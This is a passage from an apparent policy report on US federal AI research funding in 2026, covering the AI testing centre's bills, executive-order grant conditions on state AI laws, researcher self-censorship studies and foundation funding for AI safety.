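It is unclear whether Congress will provide more money for 2027. In an April letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), House members asked appropriators to fund NIST's AI work in full. Senate Republicans released their spending bills in November. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports research at NIST and two other agencies on AI, quantum information science and the weather, but gives no figure for the centre. Congress may not pass the bill. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and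 in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, Neenan (2026) wrote that another stopgap was possible. A stopgap would probably leave the centre with about the same money as before.

### The bills to put the centre into law

Congress has been considering three versions of a law for the centre. None had passed by early December 2026.

| Bill | Money for the centre | Status |
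|---|---|---|
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (Senate) | No widely reported figure | Introduced and sent to committee in February 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Passed the House Science Committee unanimously in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | Sponsors hope to pass it before 3 January 2027 |

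The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the bill from Young, Blackburn and their Democratic colleagues, would have the centre help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI systems. The centre would also work on detecting and labelling AI-generated content, a subject NIST removed from its partner agreement a year earlier.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors both House bills. He thinks it would be unhealthy for every new administration to create its own AI agency. He also considers $20 million a year "insufficient", and in committee he proposed raising it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million.

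His larger bill is harder to pass because it would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats oppose the override as he drafted it. The bill would move the centre from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in late November that he still hoped to pass the bill before Democrats take over the House. If he fails, the new majority will probably write its own version. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on the most advanced models, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

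### What a legal basis would protect

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced further than the other bills, so its text is the best guide to what the centre would gain. The table compares the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) with what happened to the centre in 2025 and 2026.

| Problem | What the bill would change |
|---|---|
| New names and missions by announcement | The law would fix the name and list the duties |
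| A director forced out after four days | Nothing, because the Commerce Department appoints the director and the bill gives no fixed term |
| A halt in public reports | Very little, because the director "may" publish evaluations but need not |
| Staff reporting to the White House | Very little, because the director must consult the president's science adviser and may send him findings directly |
| A budget of "up to" $10 million | Congress could appropriate $20 million a year, but would not have to |
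| The risk of closure | The Commerce Department would have to keep the centre for five years |

The bill's main effect would therefore be to make the centre harder to close. A secretary who wanted to close it would need Congress to change the law, or would have to wait until the law expired. The centre could still close if its funding stopped, as the Office of Technology Assessment did, even though Congress never repealed the law that created that office.

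A law doesn't guarantee staff either. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, has its own statute, but the administration has still cut its workforce by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The 2026 spending package already gives the AI testing centre some legal protection. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that agencies need approval from Congress before they move money to eliminate a programme, relocate employees or cut a programme's staff by more than 5%. That rule might cover moving three officials to the White House, but it probably doesn't cover asking them to report there informally, which may be one reason to do it that way.

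Transformer argues that a law would at least help insulate the centre from political influence. This seems too hopeful for the bill as written, which leaves publication to the director. A director would have the legal right to publish an embarrassing result but could be dismissed for doing so, and the events of April showed how quickly a director can lose the job.

The bill would also keep information that a company gives the centre confidential unless the company agreed to release it, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the company's related activities. This makes sense because companies might otherwise stop handing over models without safeguards for fear of being fined. But it means that the government could pay for evidence of a danger that no regulator may act on. The text does not make clear whether the centre's own test results count as information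 from the company, and so whether regulators could use them.

Congress could protect the findings more directly by requiring the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days, and to send the full version to the congressional committees if it withholds anything for security reasons. Officials could still classify dangerous details, but they would have to tell Congress that they had done so. The bill's closest provision is an annual report to Congress. The report must cover the centre's budget, goals and staffing, and new AI capabilities that could affect national security, but it need not list the evaluations that the centre kept secret.

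Another option is to move the work out of the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research centre sponsored by the Commerce Department. An outside organisation usually runs such a laboratory under contract, so the White House could not simply dismiss its director. The laboratory would also have more freedom to hire. But the department would still pay for the work and write the contract, which it could easily end.

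## Funding conditions on states that regulate AI, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states whose AI laws he considers too burdensome. A year later, no research grant or public university was known to have lost money this way. NSF also never gave AI regulation as its reason for ending a grant.

### From a Senate defeat to an executive order

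In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. They put this moratorium into a large tax and spending bill and tied it to federal broadband money. According to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI, under the final drafts a state would have risked its broadband funding only if it accepted a share of $500 million in new money. States could therefore have refused the new money and kept their laws. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

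The administration returned to the idea later that month in its AI Action Plan. Under the plan, agencies with AI-related discretionary grants were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and to limit funding if those rules might make it less effective. This would cover a good deal of university research, but an agency would still have to connect the state's law to the work it was funding.

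Trump dropped that connection in the executive order he signed on 11 December 2025. *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes the order as putting the plan into operation and bringing back funding conditions similar to those Congress had failed to enact.

### Which money the order reaches

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers two kinds of money. One is part of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. States are spending much less than that on building networks, partly because the administration pushed them to cut costs, which leaves about $21 billion. States had hoped to use this remainder for related purposes such as worker training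 and telehealth. The order denies states with "onerous" AI laws their share of it "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", but lets them keep their grants for building networks.

Conditions on discretionary grants matter more to researchers. Trump ordered every agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it may attach a condition to them. A state would have to refrain from enacting an AI law that conflicts with the order's policy or, if it already had one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. Bullock puts all federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. He expects that agencies won't be able to attach the condition to most of those grants, because Congress never intended them as a way to influence AI laws.

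The order does not mention universities. A grant to a state university is arguably a grant to the state, so an agency could try to apply the condition to it. A private university in the same state would have a better chance of avoiding the condition.

### Who decides that a law is too burdensome

Trump gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws, in consultation with four White House advisers. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.

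The Justice Department can also put a state's grants at risk. Trump told it to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the condition on discretionary grants can apply to any law the task force challenges. A state could therefore lose money because the government sued it, before any judge had ruled. The order contains no procedure for a state to contest being on the list.

The only state law Trump named was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to produce false results. Bullock thinks it is a bad law but doubts this reading, since the ban covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. A leaked draft of the order had also criticised California's law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Trump removed that passage, which made Bullock somewhat less sure that the administration would target AI safety laws.

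The order's exemption for laws that protect children applies only to the bill that Trump asked his advisers to draft, so the funding conditions could still apply to a child safety law. Many people believed the exemption was broader.

### What the agencies have done

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, was due to explain by 11 March 2026 how states could use the remaining money and which states were ineligible for it. Five days before the deadline, it asked for more time (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). It later promised the guidance by the end of the summer. On 3 September it released rules only for another round of network construction and postponed guidance on other uses and on which states were ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining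 BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026).

Every state is waiting for BEAD non-deployment funds, whatever its AI laws. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reports that senators from both parties asked NTIA in late September to move faster. New Hampshire had nearly $200 million at stake. Nebraska has received about $57 million of the $405 million it was first awarded, and Bamer writes in *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers* that the rest "may or may not come to the state".

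States with AI safety laws have kept their access to BEAD broadband construction money. NTIA approved the plans of all 56 states and territories, including California's. In November 2026, advocacy groups were urging California to turn down $1.4 billion because they feared the terms would override state regulations (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

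Trump set no deadline for the review of discretionary grants, and as of June 2026 the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). The closest precedent is the Energy Department's termination of grants in Democratic-leaning states, which was unrelated to AI laws.

The administration has been more active outside the grant system. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat to grants was probably not the main reason, since Governor Jared Polis had long disliked the law and had supported a federal override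 to get rid of it. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement aimed at the Colorado law, which the state had already replaced, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

### Whether the threat changed state laws

A threat to withhold funding can deter states from regulating AI even if it is never carried out. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Some of that fall occurred because four legislatures, including Texas's, hold no regular session in even-numbered years.

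If the broadband money were behind the drop, states with more of it at stake should have been less likely to pass AI laws, but the evidence for this depends on California. States without a new AI law had an average of $921 million in BEAD funding, compared with $742 million for states with one, but the first group included California, which was still in session. Brennen calculated that once California passed an AI law, as almost everyone expected, the averages would be $780 million without a law and $874 million with one.

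He found better evidence that the order affected which subjects the laws covered. States moved toward child safety and data centres, two subjects Trump had said a federal law should leave to the states. Voters also care about both, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift was due to the order.

### The legal limits on grant conditions

The federal government often uses grants to get states to do things it can't order them to do. The Supreme Court allowed this in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), when Congress withheld 5% of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. But the courts have set limits:

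- **Authority.** Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can impose a condition only if Congress has given it the power to do so.
- **Clarity.** A state must be able to see what it is agreeing to when it takes the money.
- **Relation to the programme.** The condition must have something to do with the purpose of the grant. Highway money and the drinking age passed this test because of drunk driving.
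- **No coercion.** The state must have a real choice. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found that states had none when refusing to expand Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, could cost them more than a tenth of their budgets.

The 2025 moratorium would have satisfied the first of these limits much more easily, because Congress itself would have written the condition. An executive order can't supply authority that Congress has withheld. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency uses federal money to change state policy, and that the BEAD law never mentions AI. Trump responds that conflicting AI laws threaten broadband construction. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and it is difficult to see how a law about AI companies' safety plans could prevent broadband providers from laying cable.

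In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar policy. Earlier that year, the Transportation Department had required states to help enforce immigration law to receive transport grants. The court ruled that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions.

States might still lose a case about broadband money. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions on BEAD from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law states relied on in the Rhode Island case, and told courts to overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that this restriction doesn't cover a claim about NTIA's basic authority, but Bullock describes that exception as narrow. He also notes that years of delay could discourage a legislature even if the state eventually won.

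### A state university's refused grant

Research grants have no such protection from lawsuits. Suppose a state passes a law that makes companies training the largest AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A researcher at the state university asks NSF for $600,000 to develop tests for dangerous abilities. The reviewers rate her proposal highly, but NSF says it will fund it only if the state promises not to enforce the law for three years. The university can't make that promise, because it doesn't enforce the law.

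The state would have a strong argument that NSF lacks authority to set such a condition, because Congress has not told it to bargain over AI laws. NSF has wide discretion over which research to fund, and Bullock accepts that some laws may let agencies refuse a grant for almost any reason, but choosing between proposals is quite different from demanding a concession from a legislature.

The condition's clarity would depend partly on when NSF announced it. NSF could include it in the call for proposals to give applicants notice, though a state would still object that Congress had said nothing about it. NSF's case would be weaker if it added the condition to an existing grant. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Government Technology that the Supreme Court does not allow the government to change the terms of state grants retroactively.

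The condition would also have little to do with the project. The law applies to large companies and would not make the researcher's tests slower or more expensive. If anything, companies writing safety plans would have a use for the tests.

Coercion is the state's weakest argument, because losing $600,000 would not force any legislature to do anything. The argument would be stronger if every agency imposed the same condition and the state stood to lose billions.

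The state would probably win this case, mainly by arguing that NSF lacked the authority to act. It could also sue in its own name, with its own lawyers, which individual researchers can't do. The First Amendment rulings that protected University of California researchers would not help the state much, because NSF would be objecting to the legislature's law, not to anyone's opinions.

NSF could avoid most of these problems by quietly rejecting proposals from disfavoured states without stating the condition. A stated condition is a greater threat to a legislature but much easier to challenge.

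### Fifty rulebooks

The administration's main argument is that companies can't reasonably follow fifty different sets of AI rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that a "patchwork" favours "deep-pocketed" technology companies, which can afford to comply (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). At a debate, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gave the example of some online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

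State AI laws impose a cost, though nobody has measured it well. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group led by Matt Schruers, estimates that overriding these laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the group assumes that overriding the laws would speed up adoption.

States reply that they have to act because Congress has not passed its own law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has said that an executive order can't override state laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a hasty override.

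The argument about small companies is fair for a law like Colorado's original one, which imposed a lot of paperwork on businesses that merely used AI, but it is weak against the safety laws. In California, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, and an OpenAI executive has suggested that similar state laws could amount to a national standard.

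If the administration is right that the patchwork of state AI laws is a problem, that is a reason for Congress to pass a national law. Denying a university a grant would reduce a start-up's paperwork only if the state relaxed its AI rules in response.

### The federal override bill

Congress has not passed a law stopping states from regulating AI. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would put the federal AI testing centre into law and, for three years, bar states from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

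The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills to get it through several committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing risks, report incidents and undergo outside audits. In return, it would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" in those areas.

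After Democrats won the November elections, Trahan began rewriting this bargain. Under the outline she released on 19 November, the federal rules would be a minimum, and stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). He is unlikely to pass his own version before the new Congress meets in January, because Democrats can wait a few weeks and get a bill closer to what they want, though Trump could veto that bill.

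Either version would weaken the case for funding conditions. Trump justified his order as a temporary measure until a national standard exists. If Obernolte's version passed, the administration would no longer need to use grants against the state laws it overrode. If Trahan's passed, an agency could hardly claim that Congress had authorised it to punish states for laws that Congress had just decided to keep. Until one of them passes, the order remains in force, and NTIA still has to name the states that will lose their broadband money.

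## How researchers changed what they study and how they describe it

Researchers may drop a subject before anyone tells them to, so officials can change research without ending any grants. There is fairly good evidence that economists did this after January 2025, but very little evidence about whether AI researchers did.

Researchers have changed their work under political pressure before. In 2003 a congressional employee accidentally sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly on sexual behaviour and drug use, that a conservative lobbying group later said it had written. NIH reviewed the grants, defended all of them and cancelled none. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner surveyed the researchers involved, and 82 of the 162 replied. Half had removed "red flag" words from later proposals. One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." Another 17% had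 dropped studies or not renewed them, and 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive.

### What economists stopped writing about

In February 2025, news outlets reported that NSF and other agencies were checking grant applications and their own documents for flagged words. Journalists compiled a list of 197, including "women", "diversity", "bias" and "climate crisis". The list was unofficial, and no one automatically lost a grant for using a word on it. But 130 of the 197 words also appear in the keyword list that Senator Cruz's staff had published four months earlier.

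*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) tests how economists responded, using 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post working papers online before peer review, so a change in what they write shows up there within months, while it could take years to show up in journals.

Rohner and colleagues divided American universities at the median by how much of their research spending comes from the federal government. They counted a paper as exposed to federal pressure if at least half its authors worked at the more dependent universities. They compared these papers with those from less dependent American universities and from Britain.

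They used a language model to check whether a paper's abstract used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment, because many flagged words are also ordinary technical terms. In economics, for example, "equity" often means shares in a company.

From 2025, the share of papers with a flagged word fell by 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the less dependent ones. About 11% of all papers in the sample used a flagged word, so the drop is roughly a quarter. A year-by-year comparison gives a drop of 2.5 points. Relative to British papers, the share fell by 3.0 points at the more dependent American universities and did not change at the less dependent ones.

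These estimates are not very precise. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap of 2.7 points about one time in 40, and a gap as large as the British one about one time in 15. When Rohner and colleagues follow individual economists and classify them by the university where they worked before 2025, the drop is only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance.

Some economists seem to have changed what they study, while others seem to have changed only their wording. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment. But economists at the more dependent universities used fewer flagged words about the environment and did not clearly write fewer papers on it. This suggests that they reworded their papers, which is easy because the list of flagged words leaves out most of the vocabulary of environmental economics, including "climate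 change".

### Why cancelled grants are an unlikely cause

Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship is a better explanation than lost funding for why economists wrote less about these subjects. Agencies were checking grant documents, not working papers, and fewer than a fifth of the American papers acknowledge any federal funding. The decline remained when Rohner and colleagues excluded those papers, and also when they accounted for universities closing or renaming their diversity offices, and for hiring freezes and layoffs. Economists at the more dependent universities did not write noticeably fewer papers overall.

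This is a good argument against cancelled grants as the explanation, but it doesn't show that each economist decided alone. A dean may have privately advised the economics department to be careful because the university's medical school had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Rohner and colleagues could observe only public measures, not private advice, and they accept that economists may have been responding to what they thought their universities expected.

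The comparison would also miss any change that all economists made together, because it shows only how much more one group changed than another. It can't show how freely economists wrote before 2025, when some of them may have avoided other conclusions.

The most important limitation is that the study covers economists. AI researchers depend more on NSF, which could make them more cautious, but they also work on a subject the administration wants to fund. Like economists, they post most of their papers online before peer review, so someone could repeat the study with them.

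### GenderMag and software engineering

The study closest to AI is *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (Hyrynsalmi, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a position paper based on a few cases. Its authors openly support diversity programmes.

GenderMag is a method that helps developers find and fix software features that work badly for some users, such as many women. Margaret Burnett, who co-directs the project, has also worked on making AI systems' explanations useful to more kinds of people. In 2025 NSF abruptly withdrew both grants that supported GenderMag, a few weeks after approving the project's latest annual report.

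Hyrynsalmi and colleagues say some researchers who lost money this way changed direction so they could keep supporting their students and publishing. They cite a Google Scholar search for software engineering papers containing "diversity", "equity", "inclusion" or "DEI", which found about 36,700 from 2024 and 33,000 from 2025, a 10% fall after three years of growth.

This is weak evidence. The search dates from 3 January 2026, when Google had probably not yet indexed many papers from late 2025. It also counts papers that use the words in unrelated ways, such as the "inclusion criteria" of a literature review. Many papers published in 2025 were written before anyone lost a grant.

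In another of their cases, which is better documented, European researchers submitted a paper on diversity to a leading journal with an American publisher. The editor asked them to tone it down, citing one of President Trump's orders, although the order did not restrict what journals may publish. He wanted "ensuring diversity" changed to "ensuring accuracy", which is a different claim. The researchers refused and published the paper elsewhere, which they could do because they needed a journal rather than a grant.

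Hyrynsalmi and colleagues also looked through a late-2025 survey of 280 software engineering researchers. Only a handful brought up politics, and one complained about conferences with a "usually woke" agenda. The survey had no question about political pressure, so the low number is weak evidence of how common such pressure is.

### How little is known about AI researchers

Larger surveys have covered scientists in general. *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, by Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson in The Conversation, describes one that asked scientists what they had done since January 2025 for fear of harming their careers. Of the 280 who answered, over half had reviewed or adjusted key words in proposals, almost half had reframed research topics, and more than a third had abandoned plans on at least one topic. The sample included computer scientists,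 but the article gives no separate figures for them. Reviewing key words is a very mild form of self-censorship, and a careful applicant might do it without changing anything.

Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield (2026) surveyed 4,003 researchers for *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*. Of these, 20% had avoided some topics because of state laws, many of them about teaching on race and gender. The survey did not ask whether anyone had avoided a topic because of federal funding. Among computer scientists, 38% had less research money available because of federal policy, close to the average of 40% for all fields.

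*Whose fairness?* (2026) analysed a collection of papers on bias in AI, with 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. The count did not collapse, but growth nearly stopped in 2025, which may or may not be meaningful. The study did not test for political pressure or separate American researchers from others.

The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025), computer security researchers who study the online dangers particular groups face mention colleagues who now word grant applications carefully. The researchers think proposals that focus on the technology may be easier to fund. But such a proposal would probably have to cite earlier work on social justice and marginalised people, so changing its title would do little to hide the connection.

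Some researchers have reasons for caution unrelated to grants. The Knight First Amendment Institute is helping a coalition of technology researchers challenge a policy of denying or revoking visas over work on social media platforms. The coalition told the court that its members were already cutting back their research. It had an interest in saying so, but foreign researchers who could be deported have much more to lose than a grant. A federal judge has suspended the policy while the case continues.

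Nobody knows how many AI researchers have censored themselves, or whether those who work on AI harms have done so more than those who work on safety. Harms researchers seem likely to have done so more, given which words are on the lists.

### Rewriting a proposal on hiring software

AI researchers can often describe the same work in several truthful ways. For example, a test of whether a model helps people make weapons concerns both safety and national security. Feigenbaum and Weitzner advise researchers in computer science and law to appeal to officials who believe that America must beat China in AI. They point out that even opponents of regulation want laws that help their technology and their companies.

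Researchers have a practical reason to word their proposals carefully, because software may screen them before anyone reads them. Inside Higher Ed (2025) quotes an NSF memo instructing programme officers to make the most of automated tools, especially those that identify proposals to return without review.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hiring software wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. She changes the title of her proposal from "Gender bias in automated hiring" to "Reliability of automated hiring" and removes the words "bias", "women" and "discrimination".

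| Original question | Question in the new proposal | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the software reject qualified applicants? | The same | Nothing |
| Does it reject qualified women more often than qualified men? | Does its accuracy vary between groups of applicants? | Little, if she still records applicants' sex and reports the results |
| Has it learned to prefer men from past hiring decisions? | How do flaws in the training data affect its accuracy? | Some of it, because prejudice becomes one flaw among many |
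| Does the difference break anti-discrimination law? | None | Everything |
| What should a rejected woman be able to demand from the employer? | None | Everything |

The proposal keeps most of its technical questions but none of the legal ones. That leaves the legal scholar on her team with no work to do, so he is probably dropped from the proposal too.

She can keep even the technical questions only if she is careful about what "reliable" means. Suppose 800 qualified men and 200 qualified women apply for jobs. The software wrongly rejects 10% of the men and 30% of the women, or 140 people. After an update, it rejects 5% of the men and 35% of the women, or 110 people. The overall error rate has fallen from 14% to 11%, so a researcher who reports only that rate would call the software more reliable and the update a success, even though women are worse off.

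A more basic problem arises if a researcher measures reliability by how well hiring software predicts an employer's past decisions. If the employer used to reject good female applicants, software that copied his prejudice exactly would get a perfect score. She needs a separate measure of who was qualified, such as a blind assessment by outside experts. The need for that measure is obvious in a study of bias, but a reviewer might cut it from a study of reliability to save money.

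Other projects lose much less. Researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities can call their work security research and change almost nothing about it. The federal AI testing centre similarly kept most of its testing when it dropped "safety" from its name. Political scientists who compare state AI laws have the least room to reword their projects, because the laws are what they study.

### Whether rewording is worth it

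The best argument for rewording is that the work continues. The researcher studying hiring software keeps her team, and in three years there will be data on how often the software rejects women. If she refuses on principle, she may lose the team and the data may never be collected. Emphasising what a funder cares about is also neither new nor dishonest, as long as she does the work she describes.

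Researchers adapted their language to earlier administrations too. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, found that the share of new NIH grants containing terms the agency now screens for rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024. Much of the rise came from the same researchers changing how they wrote. Science loses very little if a researcher adds a sentence about equity to please one administration and deletes it to please the next.

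But other words in a grant are related to who takes part in the research. Xie and colleagues compared grants with the clinical trials those grants funded. When a grant's title named Black people, the share of Black participants in its trials was 60 percentage points higher than when the grant did not mention them.

Xie and colleagues also studied what happened when NIH had such words removed. In March 2025 the agency told its staff to have "the DEI language removed" from some grants before releasing money. A health department spokesman told Inside Higher Ed that NIH had "never prohibited the use of any particular words", which is hard to reconcile with this instruction. The researchers found 281 projects that NIH was still funding but whose summaries had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. Only 16% of these stayed in NIH's official count of minority health research, compared with 99%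 of projects with unchanged summaries.

The changes often went beyond vocabulary. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named a particular group of people, and found that the stated aims had also changed in 49. It is unclear how many teams then did different research. Trials linked to the edited projects were almost as likely to continue as other trials. Somewhat more of them stopped naming the group in their rules on who could take part, but this comparison rests on very few trials.

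Rewording therefore keeps other people from finding the work, even when it continues. Someone searching NSF's records for studies of discrimination by AI would miss the hiring project. A legislator might conclude that nobody is working on the problem, or that researchers have lost interest in it. Text searches have already become harder to interpret. Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose. Some of that change comes from a decline in climate research and some from new wording, but readers can't tell from the totals alone how much comes from each.

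Hyrynsalmi and colleagues object to any renaming and want researchers to speak openly about their values. They worry, reasonably, that if everyone who studies discrimination describes their work as research on reliability, they implicitly accept that discrimination is not a fit subject for public research, and the next student will find it harder to propose. Critics of the research can also object, because taxpayers should be able to see what they are paying for, and a vague title may confirm the suspicion that researchers are hiding something.

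Rewording an application may not protect it for long. In December 2025, NIH began checking applications against at least 235 terms. A lawsuit alleges that NIH built the list from words common in the grants it had terminated earlier that year. If that is true, an agency can add applicants' new euphemisms to its list as soon as it notices them.

Rewording also fails when officials object to the subject itself. Xie and colleagues found that NIH grants naming sexual and gender minorities were about 38 percentage points more likely to be terminated, even after accounting for the number of listed words in each grant. A reworded abstract probably would not have taken a misinformation project off the White House's list of NSF grants to end.

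On balance, the researcher who studies hiring should reword her proposal if the new version still commits her to measuring errors separately for men and women and publishing both figures. If she has to give that up, she would be doing a different project, and she might do better to look for another funder.

### Keeping a record

Researchers can also help keep a record of lost work. Grant Witness, the project for which Ross tracks terminated grants, asks them to report disruptions through a form, by email or through the encrypted messaging service Signal. These reports matter most for suspensions, which official records omit. Xie and colleagues relied on the project's lists to find that NIH had ended some grants more often than their wording could explain. Researchers may hesitate to report, however, because doing so could draw attention to their remaining grants. *Trump’s ‘fear factor’*,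 from the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, describes a researcher who avoided press coverage of a programme even though it depended on publicity to reach the people it was meant to help.

A team that rewords a grant should keep dated copies of the original proposal, the approved aims and any request to change them. The NIH database doesn't show a summary's earlier text or the date of an edit, so without these copies nobody can later tell whether the research plan changed or only its wording. The copies could also be valuable evidence in a lawsuit. The hiring researcher should keep applicants' sex in her data, with suitable privacy protection, so that another researcher could return to the original question under a friendlier government.

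Many scientists also try to separate their findings from advocacy. The hiring researcher could publish the error rates and let others argue for or against a law. This is good practice anyway, because it lets people who disagree about regulation trust the same figures, and it answers the fair complaint that public money should not pay for lobbying. But it offers only limited protection, as CDC's firearm researchers found after the Dickey Amendment, and none against a keyword search. It also helps little when the research question is which AI law works best, because any honest answer will sound like advocacy to people who favored a different law.

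## Replacement money from foundations, companies and other governments

Researchers who lose a federal grant, or who won't reword a proposal to get one, can apply to foundations, companies and other governments. These sources offer far more money for technical AI safety research than NSF ever did. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. NSF's AI safety programme awarded about $10 million a year, some of it from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Researchers who study false information, discrimination or AI law have much less funding to apply for.

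### How much foundations give, and how fast

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its staff think AI could transform the world within a few years, and they want the field to be ready for the other donors they expect.

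Coefficient has also become quicker at approving grants. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for one institute 12 days after first speaking with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. The institute aims to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

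Most university researchers can't simply apply for this money, because Coefficient usually finds its grantees itself. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a platform that passes on donations, Coefficient had open calls in early November for training programmes, events and new organisations, but none for a professor's research project.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, suits academics better but gives much less. It put about $10 million into 27 AI safety projects in 2025. It ran three calls for proposals in 2026 and was due to decide on two by the end of the summer, but had announced no winners by 1 November. The head of its programme left in July for the OpenAI Foundation.

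The table also lists three other funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Survival and Flourishing Fund with his own money, and Moskovitz joined him as a donor in 2026. BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026.

| Funder | Money for AI safety | Time to a decision | Who gets it |
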